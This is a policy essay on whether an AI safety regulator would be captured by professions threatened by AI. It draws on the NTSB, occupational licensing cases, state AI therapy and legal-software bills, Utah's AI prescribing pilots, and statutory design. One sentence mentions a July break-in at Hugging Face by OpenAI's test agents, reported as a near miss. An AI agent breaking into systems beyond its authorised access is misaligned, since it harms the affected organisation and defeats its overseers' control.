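The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railroads, roads, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. Congress created it within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it from the department in 1974 because the department's own rules might contribute to an accident.

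Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The rate stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). These figures are somewhat flattering because the NTSB itself judges whether a response is acceptable and excludes recommendations that are still open. Recipients have so far carried out about 68% of the more than 15,700 recommendations it has issued.

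This is still a lot of influence for an agency that can only give advice. Its investigations are public and often follow disasters that have been in the news for weeks, so officials who ignore its advice risk being blamed for the next disaster. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the Board made urgent recommendations in March and the transportation secretary acted on them at once.

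The lack of power also makes the Board less useful to an industry that wants protection. A railroad that wanted to hold back trucks would get more from an agency that could restrict them. Congress expanded the Board's duties to include helping the victims of air disasters and their families in 1996 and investigating commercial space accidents in 2022, but neither duty involves protecting an industry. The Board does depend on the companies it investigates. It lets manufacturers and airlines take part in the technical work because they know their own machines best, and an AI investigator would need similar help from OpenAI or Google.

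The drawback of the National Transportation Safety Board's narrow role is that regulators can reject its recommendations. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to federal transportation agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with responses the Board considered unacceptable. In 2018, five passengers drowned when a helicopter on an open-door photography flight crashed in New York's East River. The company had used an exception for "aerial photography" to operate under looser rules, and the Board asked the FAA to limit the exception to real photographic work. The FAA preferred to rely on guidance to its inspectors, and the Board gave up on the request in 2025.

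Investigators also usually arrive after people have died. In the Washington case, NTSB staff searched several years of flight data for close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport, which would have been more valuable before the collision. An AI investigator could start with near misses, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, but it could not stop a developer from releasing a model that helps people make a biological weapon.

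The Board's influence depends partly on other agencies' powers. When it persuades the FAA, the FAA can make a rule that binds every airline. An AI investigator with no regulator behind it would have to persuade each developer separately, and a developer rushing to release its next model could decline. An investigative board would therefore work better alongside a regulator than in place of one, though adding the regulator brings back some of the risk of drift.

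### How often do agencies drift?

We can't tell from these cases, or from the worse ones critics usually cite, how often safety agencies end up protecting an industry. Historians and economists study agencies that drifted more than agencies that did their jobs. Suppose that 10 of 100 safety agencies drift, and that scholars write books about 8 of those 10 and about 4 of the other 90. Someone who read all twelve books would find that two-thirds of the agencies in them had drifted, when the true share was a tenth. The genetic engineering committee and the NTSB are biased evidence in the other direction, because they were chosen for this section for having stayed narrow.

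Research on how often agencies die shows how large such a bias can be. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman looked at 421 federal agencies in the 1970s and found that only 27, or 6%, had ended. His sample left out agencies that were both created after 1923 and ended before 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, instead followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. His paper gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The two studies covered different periods and kinds of agency, so the choice of sample can't explain the whole difference, but it clearly matters a great deal.

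Ending an agency often changes less than it appears to. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost its name, place in government and functions as a separate body, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. He found that agencies were more likely to end when their political opponents came to power. Using data on agencies from the same period, Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that the risk of ending doesn't simply fall with age, contrary to what scholars had long assumed. They argue that politicians need time to learn what an agency is like before they decide to get rid of it.

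Nobody appears to have made a similar count of agencies that drifted toward protecting an industry, which would be much harder. A researcher can look up when an agency closed, but would have to examine hundreds of decisions to judge whether it had protected anyone, and others might disagree about many of them. Any precise figure for the chance that an AI safety body would drift is therefore a judgment, even when it comes with a long list of historical examples.

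Agencies that last may also have more supporters than those that don't. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares three agencies that Congress abolished, including the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, with the National Endowment for the Arts, which survived. It argues that an active network of supporters helps an agency resist abolition. A safety body that never does an industry any favors may have few supporters when its opponents win an election, so the agencies that survive long enough to become famous may disproportionately be those that gained an industry's support. Such support isn't always enough, however, and the chemical companies' backing failed to save a program in 2023.

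## Do threatened industries need an AI regulator to slow AI?

For most purposes, threatened industries already have better tools for slowing AI than a frontier safety body would give them. State laws make it illegal to practice medicine, law or therapy without a license, and professional associations and unions have been lobbying state legislatures for generations. In Ball's story, a teachers' union turns to the state's AI office, but a real union might not bother. That could change if Congress overrode state laws or the states stopped cooperating.

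### Licensing and the dentists of North Carolina

About 5% of American workers needed a government license in the 1950s. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger put the share at 29% in a 2013 paper, and estimated that a license raised hourly pay by about 18%. Typically, a state legislature defines what counts as practicing a profession and forbids anyone without a license to do it. A board of mostly members of the profession then enforces the rule. Licensing is useful because patients can't easily judge a surgeon before the operation. But a definition that keeps out quacks can also keep out cheaper substitutes, including software, which can't get a license.

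A profession can act against new competitors through an existing state board, as North Carolina's dentists did. State law counts anyone who "removes stains, accretions or deposits" from teeth as practicing dentistry, as the FTC (2011) noted in its case against the state's dental board. Six of the board's eight members had to be practicing dentists, according to the DePaul University College of Law. When salons and mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board. From 2006 it sent at least 47 official letters telling these businesses to stop.

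The board could have asked a court to decide whether whitening was dentistry, but it relied on the letters. Evidence of intent is usually hard to find in capture cases, but the FTC found that board members meant the letters to stop the whitening businesses. The board replied that it was protecting the public from cheaper, lower-quality treatment. According to Antitrust News & Notes (2011), the judge rejected that defense because antitrust law favors competition whatever its effect on safety or quality. The case therefore never settled how safe the kiosks were. But most of the dentists' complaints were about low prices and few mentioned harm to customers, so the letters probably meet all three conditions for protecting incumbents.

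In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6-3 against the board, holding that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is open to antitrust suits unless the state actively supervises it. The dissenters pointed out that practitioners have long run medical and dental boards, and warned of far-reaching effects on how states regulate professions, according to JD Supra.

The ruling left the professions with plenty of power. Doyle (2015) noted in *Supreme Court says ‘open wide’ to North Carolina teeth-whitening business* that it did not strike down the state's restrictions on whitening. A state can still keep newcomers out by passing a law or by properly supervising a board that excludes them. Fox News reported that the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that sued several dental boards, had already counted at least 14 states that changed their laws or regulations to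 exclude non-dentists. The case also took nine years from the first letters to the ruling, and few AI start-ups could wait that long.

### Lawyers and software that writes legal documents

Rules against the unauthorized practice of law similarly protect lawyers, who used them against software long before ChatGPT. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for filling in legal forms, at the request of a committee that policed unauthorized practice. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted such programs, provided they carried a clear notice that they were not a substitute for a lawyer.

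North Carolina's bar had a longer fight with LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online. LegalZoom filed an antitrust suit a few months after the dental ruling, and the two sides settled that October. LegalZoom agreed to have a local lawyer review its blank templates. The review costs very little per customer because the lawyer checks each template once, however many people use it.

Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 199* (2025) would have gone much further, requiring anyone selling AI software that generates legal documents to have a Nevada lawyer review every document before a customer received it. Ball cited this clause when he warned about a central AI regulator, but it came from a state senator's bill and needed no such regulator.

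The safety argument for review is that a family can lose its house because of a badly drafted will, and may not discover the mistake until the person who could correct it is dead. Whether that justifies checking every document depends on how often the software makes serious mistakes. Suppose a lawyer's check adds $100 to the price of a $20 will and catches 80% of serious mistakes, which cost heirs $3,000 each on average. If the software makes a serious mistake in one will out of 100, the check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $3,000 = $24 per will. If it makes one in every ten wills, the check saves $240. The check saves more than it costs only if the error rate is above about 4%.

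The Nevada bill would have applied regardless of the software's error rate and had no exemption for simple documents, although anyone can buy a printed will form without a lawyer checking it. It would have burdened the software seller and given lawyers work whether or not a risk justified it, so it probably meets the test for protection.

However, there is no evidence that lawyers asked for it. The bill's sponsor, Dina Neal, and two high school students presented it at its April hearing, and nobody else testified in favor, according to Nevada Current's *Lawmaker seeks to establish guardrails, ‘some accountability’ around artificial intelligence* (2025). Neal wanted to protect consumers and was also worried about job losses. A politician can evidently propose a protective rule without a lobbyist suggesting it.

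The same bill would have stopped public school teachers from using AI to write lesson plans. The Nevada State Education Association, a statewide teachers' union, asked legislators to delete that ban, arguing in *NSEA Seeks Amendment to Senate Bill 199* (2025) that overworked teachers needed the help. An amendment replaced the ban with a working group, according to The Nevada Independent's *Here's what the Nevada Legislature is doing to expand, regulate the use* (2025). The bill then stalled in the Senate's finance committee. Teachers' unions may fight AI that replaces teachers, as Ball expected, but this one defended AI that did part of its members' work for them.

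New York Senate bill S7263, as introduced in 2025, would have let users sue a chatbot's operator over advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, in fields including medicine and law. Operators could not have avoided liability just by telling users they were talking to a machine. Such a law would push a cautious company to make its chatbot refuse many legal and medical questions, including easy ones it would answer correctly.

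Professions sometimes back laws that don't shield them from competition. California's medical association co-sponsored AB 489, which only forbids AI systems from implying that they hold a health care license. The law doesn't meet the test for protection, because a company can still sell its product as long as it doesn't mislead patients.

### AI therapy in Illinois and Nevada

Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy, *Public Act 104-0054*, is the clearest success so far for a threatened profession. It forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they can't let it communicate with clients therapeutically, detect emotions or make treatment decisions on its own. They must approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

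Illinois's licensing department, IDFPR, says it worked with legislators and the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers on the law prohibiting AI therapy. In *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the department said the law would protect patients "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's thousands of qualified providers.

AI therapy can endanger patients. The department cited a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional recovering addict. At a hearing on Nevada's similar bill, representatives of the social workers' association said that people had died by suicide after using AI therapy. A desperate person may be unable to judge whether a chatbot's advice is good.

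That supports strict rules for untested chatbots, but the Illinois ban also covers systems that work. In a small 2025 trial by Dartmouth researchers, people with depression who used a chatbot called Therabot for several weeks reported a 51% average drop in symptoms. The researchers compared them with people on a waiting list, not with a therapist's patients, and staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger. But even a company with far better evidence couldn't offer Therabot to the public in Illinois as therapy, because the law has no procedure for proving that a system is safe. Legislators have since considered a bill to exempt research programs.

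Utah passed a milder law the same year. It requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits how they can use personal information. If rules like these, together with testing, would prevent most of the harm, the rest of the Illinois ban mainly protects therapists. The Illinois law probably serves partly to keep users safe and partly to protect therapists from competition.

Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans AI systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as mental health care if a person provided it, with fines of up to $15,000 per violation. A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to fit into that definition. The law may therefore block a tested therapy product while leaving people free to confide in ChatGPT. Rules written for a profession work best against products built to replace that profession, not against general-purpose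 frontier models.

### Truck drivers

The Teamsters have tried to protect truck drivers through state legislatures. In 2023 they supported AB 316, a California bill to require a trained human operator in every self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying the state's motor vehicles department already had the authority to regulate such trucks. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In 2025 the union supported a proposal in Boston to require human operators in robotaxis.

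The bills had a reasonable safety argument. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, and the people it might hit never agreed to the risk. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. On the other hand, Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. Waymo has an interest in that result, and it may not apply to trucks on highways.

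AB 316 would have required a human operator in self-driving trucks for at least five years while the state gathered evidence. Requiring an operator during early testing is sensible, but a fixed five-year minimum is harder to justify by the risk, because it would have applied even if driverless trucks turned out to be much safer after two years. It would also have preserved drivers' jobs by removing most of the reason to buy a driverless truck. The five-year minimum therefore probably meets the test for protection.

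After losing, the union went back to the same legislature and then to a city council. It had no reason to ask an office that tests AI models for bioweapons risk to require drivers in trucks.

### Utah overrules its doctors

The tools industries already have to slow AI don't always work, and Utah offers the most direct evidence. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can relax a state rule for an individual company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

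In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic could renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A doctor must approve every renewal at first. Once a group of drugs has had 250 renewals, the state can let the AI renew those drugs without prior approval. The system can't prescribe controlled substances or change a dose.

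On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program. The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said the board was advisory and suggested its members should have raised the matter in a public meeting. Unlike North Carolina's dentists, who had been able to act on their own authority, Utah's doctors could only ask the state to act.

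The doctors still gained some influence. The board now has a working group that reviews proposals for new pilots. The 250-renewal threshold now applies to each group of drugs separately instead of to all drugs together, and the state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. These look like real safety improvements, since a system that correctly renews blood pressure pills 250 times may still mishandle antidepressants.

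In October 2026, Utah also began letting an AI from Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and issue new prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Another company, Expect Fitness, can assess patients and prescribe physical therapy exercises. Utah has a strong reason to experiment because up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioral health care, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

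The pilots have produced little evidence so far. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit. The state also had no solid evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctors keep more of a role in the program than it might seem, because every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name and each company must employ one.

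Utah could do this because its legislature had taken the final decision away from the board. Other states could copy Utah, but associations of doctors or therapists that see what happened there will probably try to stop them.

### Has anyone lobbied a frontier safety body?

Media and entertainment groups have come closest to doing what Ball predicted. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill, in 2024, and more than 100 people in Hollywood signed a separate letter supporting it. Actors have a lot to lose from AI, but the bill did nothing for their pay or control over their likenesses, which the union was pursuing through contracts and separate laws. Some members may simply have been worried about catastrophe, like many other people.

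In Europe, publishers, musicians and other rights holders lobbied the EU AI Office directly while it was overseeing the code of practice for general-purpose models. They wanted stronger copyright duties but got less than they asked for, and in July 2025 a large coalition of them complained that the result didn't protect their work. Copyright was already part of the Office's job under the AI Act, so the episode supports Ball's prediction that threatened industries will lobby a frontier regulator, but only for cases where the law gives the regulator authority over something they want.

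Media companies have stronger tools than an AI regulator, such as copyright law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. No safety regulator has won anything comparable for a threatened industry.

In the United States, the best evidence from the 2026 bills is against Ball's scenario. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the Great American AI Act a "hard no", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft would have given the federal testing center a permanent legal basis and set up licensing for auditors of frontier developers. If the unions had wanted a frontier safety body to use against AI, they might have supported the draft and asked for a clause on jobs. Instead, they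 objected that it would block state laws and favor a handful of very rich companies. One joint statement can't show what they would do once such a body existed.

Legislators have mostly kept the two subjects apart as well. Mary Edly-Allen, an Illinois state senator, sponsored both the AI therapy law and the state's 2026 frontier bill, but the frontier bill dealt with catastrophic risk and auditing, and passed almost unanimously. The main exception is Hawley and Blumenthal's federal testing bill, which refers to healthy labor markets. Campaign spending shows a similar separation. Leading the Future and Public First Action, two of the best-funded groups campaigning over AI policy before the November midterms, got much of their money from AI companies and investors. Doctors' and teachers' organizations also spend heavily on elections, but on many issues at once, so their spending reveals little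 about what they want from an AI regulator.

All of this evidence is limited because there has been little to lobby. The United States doesn't yet have a frontier safety body with the power to restrict models under a permanent statute. Lawyers may be ignoring the testing center because it can't do anything for them, and they might take an interest in a stronger successor.

### What preemption would change

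The strongest reason to expect such interest is that Congress might take away the state tools, though the current proposals would leave most of them in place. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, and the FRONTIER Act would displace certain state duties on frontier developers. A rule about who may practice therapy regulates a service, so it would probably survive either bill. Broader preemption is possible, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

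Suppose lawyers across the country would gain $200 million from the contract-review rule in the earlier example, and have $10 million to spend on getting it. They could campaign in five states, each with 8% of the market. A win in one state would be worth $16 million, so with a 50% chance in each, their expected gain is 5 × 0.5 × $16 million = $40 million. Or they could lobby a federal body limited to catastrophic risk, with perhaps a 2% chance of getting a nationwide rule. Their expected gain would then be only $4 million, less than the $10 million they would spend. If the body's mandate also covered harm to labor markets, their chance might be 25%, for an expected gain of $50 million.

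| Federal body's mandate | Expected gain from the body | Expected gain from the states | Expected gain from the states if Congress preempts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk only | $4 million | $40 million | Nothing |
| Catastrophic risk and labor markets | $50 million | $40 million | Nothing |

In this invented example, preemption alone doesn't make the narrow body worth lobbying, because $4 million is still less than $10 million, but it gives lawyers much more reason to want a wider mandate. A wider mandate improves their best option by $10 million while the state route is open, and by $50 million, before subtracting the cost of the campaign, once Congress closes it. A Congress that preempts state rules on the professions while creating a new AI agency should therefore expect pressure to widen the agency's mandate.

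General-purpose chatbots give the professions another reason to look beyond licensing. A state can ban a therapy app or make a document company hire lawyers, but millions of people ask ChatGPT about their marriage or their lease. A regulator with authority over the model could make it refuse such questions everywhere, which no licensing board can do. Lawyers and therapists would still need a statute that let the regulator consider bad advice. If they had enough votes in Congress for that, they could also ask for a direct ban on chatbots giving legal or medical advice, or for more power for an agency that already oversees their field, such as the FDA in medicine. A direct ban would be more certain to help them, but legislators would have to defend it to everyone who uses a chatbot, while a vague phrase in a safety law would attract much less attention.

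## Which features of a statute kept agencies to their purpose?

A vague phrase matters most in a statute that also lets the agency decide who may sell a product. It also matters who funds the agency and who may sue it. The records of the older agencies give some idea of which features do the most to keep an agency to its purpose.

### Why legislators restrict an agency in advance

Congress can respond to an agency that strays by passing another law, but that seldom restores the original bargain, according to McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), which developed an argument they had made in 1987. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how widely an agency polices AI, where 0 means not at all and 10 means every kind of harm, including lost jobs. The House wants 3, the Senate wants 4 and the president wants 8, and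 they settle on 5. A few years later the agency has crept up to 7. The House and Senate want 5 back, but the president likes 7 better and vetoes their bill. If the agency goes to 9, all three will want to rein it in, but the president will still accept nothing below 7. The agency has moved the policy for good, although no politician has changed their mind. (The example ignores veto overrides, which are rare.)

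Legislators who foresee an agency drifting from its purpose can write procedures that slow it down. If the agency has to announce its plans, take comments and publish its evidence, the groups that backed the law have time to object before its policy changes. A statute can also favor some groups, for example by deciding who gets a hearing and who has to prove what.

According to the theory, these procedures tie an agency to the coalition that passed the law, which may not represent the public. McCubbins and his colleagues expected the agency's policy to change as the favored groups' wishes changed. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic help pass a safety bill, well-designed procedures could keep the agency attentive to them for decades.

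The evidence that such procedures work as intended is mixed. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) cites a study by Balla of how a federal health agency handled comments on a new system for paying doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose fees than to the people the reform was supposed to help. This suggests that a comment period may not protect AI start-ups from the medical profession.

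Kenneth Shepsle distinguishes drift by officials from drift by later politicians. Protecting against both is difficult because a procedure that helps today's Congress supervise an agency will also help the next Congress steer it toward a different purpose. MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, suggest that legislators use deadlines to limit both kinds of drift, because an agency with a deadline has to write its rules while the people who passed the law are still in office. Gersen warns that unreasonable deadlines may produce bad rules that courts then overturn.

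Barkow (2010) argued in *Insulating Agencies* that lawyers paid too much attention to whether a president could fire an agency's leaders. She put more weight on funding, limits on officials' later jobs, and relations with other agencies and the states. But she was writing about cases where all the powerful groups are on the same side, as when banks' interests conflict with their borrowers'. Her advice therefore fits the fear that a safety body would favor leading developers better than the fear that it would favor lawyers, whom OpenAI would oppose.

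### The record

| Feature | Where it helped to prevent protection | Where it invited protection | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry control | Accident investigators and the chemical security program had none | Trucking and airlines | Strong |
| Economic goals | The genetic engineering committee had none | Trucking, airlines, steel tariffs | Strong |
| Definition of harm | Chemical security, with its list of substances and amounts | Cable television, steel tariffs | Fairly strong |
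| Who sets thresholds | SB 1047 after its amendments | SB 1047 as first drafted | Weak, since neither version became law |
| Burden of proof | The court ruling against the limits on pay cable | New truckers had to prove a public need | Moderate |
| Sunset clause | The law that set a closing date for the airline board | No clear case, but one ended the chemical security program | Weak |
| Funding | Gujarat's auditors, once a central pool paid them | Gujarat's auditors when factories paid them | Moderate |
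| Number of industries | Airlines had a regulator separate from the railroads' | Railroads with trucks, broadcasters with cable | Fairly strong |
| Right to object or sue | HBO's suit against the film rule | Established truckers could oppose new ones | Moderate |

These features usually appeared together, so their effects are hard to separate. The ICC and the CAB, for example, had both entry control and an economic mandate, so we can't tell from their records which mattered more.

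### Entry, purpose and the definition of harm

A licensing agency can protect established companies just by delaying, as World Airways discovered, so it matters what the law allows when the agency does nothing. If a newcomer may go ahead unless the agency objects, its competitors have to get the agency to act, and a court can then examine the agency's reasons. The law on new chemicals worked that way until 2016, when Congress began requiring the EPA to decide before a company could go ahead. The EPA has usually been late since.

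An agency without control over entry can still protect incumbents, as the FCC did when it held cable back for years through rules about what cable companies could show. Such an agency also could not block a dangerous model. A reasonable compromise would let a model go ahead unless the agency objects within a fixed time and on listed grounds, though an understaffed agency might still let a dangerous one through.

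An economic goal in the mandate lets officials protect an industry while obeying the law. An agency without such a goal should still be able to consider costs. If a $5 million test and a $50 million test catch the same dangers, the agency ought to choose the cheaper one. A statute can let the agency weigh compliance costs but forbid it to consider the income that other businesses lose to a new product.

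A court can enforce a precise definition of harm, but a numerical threshold doesn't by itself make the definition narrow. A threshold of $1 billion in economic loss might include law firms' lost fees, which a threshold of $1 billion in property damage excludes.

The effect of precise wording can also change as the world changes. Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, also call this drift, though it requires no action by officials. With 3% annual inflation, a $1 billion threshold would be worth only about $550 million in today's money after 20 years, so the law would cover smaller accidents. Callander and Krehbiel find that giving an agency some discretion can offset such changes when the legislature is too divided to act. But an agency that can update a threshold can also do so for bad reasons.

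### Thresholds, proof and expiry

SB 1047's first draft would have let a new state agency change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models at any time. A narrower clause could let an agency exempt more companies on its own but require a legislative vote to cover more. A tutoring start-up would then have little reason to fear that the agency would extend the rules to it. But as training gets cheaper, a small developer below the threshold may one day build something dangerous, and the agency would have to wait for the legislature before it could cover that developer.

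Another option is to set controls by formula. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts one from bank regulation for the AI systems that developers use internally. The formula multiplies a model's computing power by how independently it acts and how many other systems it can affect, and the last two are measured relative to the industry's leaders. Suppose a model scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40. If the industry's most widely connected model doubles its reach, the first model's 0.5 becomes 0.25 and its score falls to 20, although it is as dangerous as before. Mehta partly addresses this by setting a minimum for the most capable models and letting a worrying test result tighten controls immediately.

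A formula removes some opportunities for lobbying, but someone still has to choose it and estimate its inputs. Mehta also notes that in 2023 American officials tightened their rules for deciding which financial firms need stricter supervision, then in 2026 proposed partly reversing the change.

The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose tests show that 65 of 100 new models are safe and 5 are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 30. A regulator that may approve only models proved safe will hold back 35, while one that may block only models proved dangerous will hold back 5. Lobbyists can most easily influence decisions about the 30 uncertain models. New companies' models will probably be overrepresented among those 30 because the regulator knows less about the companies.

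Putting the burden of proof on the agency therefore protects newcomers, but it can also protect dangerous products, as the failed asbestos ban showed. A statute can instead raise the standard over time, for example by letting the agency hold back a model for 30 days on limited evidence and requiring much stronger evidence to continue. A company facing an unjustified order would then know when it would end, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the June order.

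Expiry dates restrain an agency only if renewal is difficult, because an agency that can renew a 30-day order indefinitely can effectively impose a permanent ban. The ICC's certificates and the FCC's cable rules had no such time limits, so the case for expiring orders rests more on reasoning than on history.

Sunset clauses apply the same idea to a whole agency or program. After Congress decided to end airline regulation, it used one well by setting a date for the CAB to close. A sunset is much riskier for a program that legislators want to keep. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, a program that needs four renewals has a 66% chance of surviving them all.

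A renewal bill also gives threatened industries an opportunity, because legislators who want to save the safety body may accept a clause about jobs to win the last few votes. It would be safer if only the strongest powers expired, such as the power to block a model, while testing and record-keeping continued. The government would then keep its experts, many of whom might not come back after a lapse.

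### Money, industries and lawsuits

An agency funded by annual appropriations has to please Congress, and one funded by fees may want to please the companies that pay them. Barkow's example of weak appropriations is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose inflation-adjusted budget had not grown significantly in decades. Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on a particular investigation, which is often easier than changing the agency's statute. A legislator close to the teachers' unions could use the same budget process to ask for an inquiry into AI tutoring.

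Fees give an agency more independence only if companies can't choose who collects them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks and savings institutions could often switch regulators by changing their charters. Two federal agencies funded by these institutions' fees competed to attract them, and according to Barkow they did so by overriding state consumer protection laws. Congress later abolished one of the two agencies. Dean Ball's plan for competing private certifiers has the same weakness if developers pay their certifiers directly. A compulsory fee set by law would avoid much of this problem if there were only one regulator or if a public body assigned the certifiers.

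Scholars disagree about how many industries an agency should regulate. Gersen credits the law professor Jonathan Macey with the argument that an agency with only one industry will hear that industry's views constantly. An agency with several industries hears a wider range of views, but the ICC and the FCC used rules on one industry they regulated to protect another. This risk is greatest when the industries compete. A body that regulated both AI developers and doctors would face that risk, while one that regulated only developers would be more likely to become too friendly with them.

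An agency with authority over nearly every industry may have too few political allies. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, the Federal Trade Commission challenged undertakers, pharmacists, opticians and many others in the 1970s. Congress then halted the commission's most controversial investigations and gave itself a veto over its rules. The commission had been trying to increase competition in some of those professions, so in this case Congress did more than the agency to protect incumbents.

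A right to sue can help either side. HBO used it to overturn the film rule, and Jeremy Rifkin used it to delay a field test that a federal agency had approved. A statute could let a developer challenge an order against its model but not let competitors or threatened professions challenge an approval. That would keep the Teamsters and the bar associations out of court, but nobody could then sue over a careless approval. The statute could give that right to an official advocate for public safety. Barkow favors public advocates inside agencies, and the Tobin Project, a research group, includes official "devil's advocates" in its list of remedies for capture. The advocate would need secure funding so that the agency couldn't eliminate the position to avoid objections.

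### What the courts have changed

*Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court ruling against deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, makes it harder for an agency to claim new authority under an old statute, as the FCC did with cable. But Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, and judges then mainly check whether the agency has stayed within it. *Loper Bright* therefore offers much less protection against such expansion if a statute covers "other serious harms that the director identifies".

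The ruling may also make it harder for an agency to decline new work. Gersen points out that agencies don't always want more power. The Environmental Protection Agency once argued that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and lost in the Supreme Court. A safety body's director might not want to regulate AI therapy, but a judge could decide that a broadly worded statute covers it.

The major questions doctrine also limits unexpected claims of power. Under it, the Supreme Court has expected clear authorization from Congress before the government claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Control over whether AI may do lawyers' work would probably qualify. In February 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a law allowing the president to "regulate … importation" in an emergency did not authorize tariffs. But the six justices in the majority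 disagreed about the doctrine's role, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concluded that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous".

The tariff case also shows how much can happen before a court rules. The government had collected more than $200 billion by the time it lost. Importers can ask for refunds, but a start-up that went bankrupt while waiting for a ruling can't easily be revived.

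The largest change came on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Court overruled a 1935 decision that had supported the independence of dozens of commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing on the government's behalf all count as executive power. An AI commission that could block a model would almost certainly have some of that power, so the president could fire its members at will.

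The Court did not say exactly where executive power ends. On the same day, it upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors (5–4, according to Ballotpedia). A board that only investigated AI accidents and gave advice would have a better claim to independence than one that licensed models, but the question is open.

Congress can still require Senate approval of nominees, a minimum number of members for a decision, or a supermajority vote. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a supermajority rule could force the president's appointees to win over a member of the other party. But a president could fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty, and then the commission couldn't act. Legislators who add a voting rule therefore need to consider what would happen in that case. Developers couldn't release any new models if the law required a license for each one,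 and the commission couldn't stop any if the law let them go ahead unless it objected.

### A president who can fire everyone

More presidential control should make some kinds of drift less likely. The ambitious official in Ball's story, who courts the teachers' union to expand a small agency, would have to worry about a president who wants AI in schools. Before she joined the Supreme Court, Elena Kagan argued that presidents consider the general public more than narrow interests because the whole country elects them. (She dissented in *Slaughter*.) That is some reason to expect a president to resist favoring a single profession.

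But presidents also need donors and allies. Barkow drew on work by Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz to argue that White House review of regulations can increase industry's influence, partly because it gets less publicity than an agency's own procedures. Cass Sunstein and Richard Pildes argued instead that such review can reduce pressure from interest groups. Both could be right about different groups. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can call the president directly, while a state association of therapists will find it easier to reach a legislator back home. Presidential control therefore probably reduces the danger from most threatened professions and increases the danger from leading developers.

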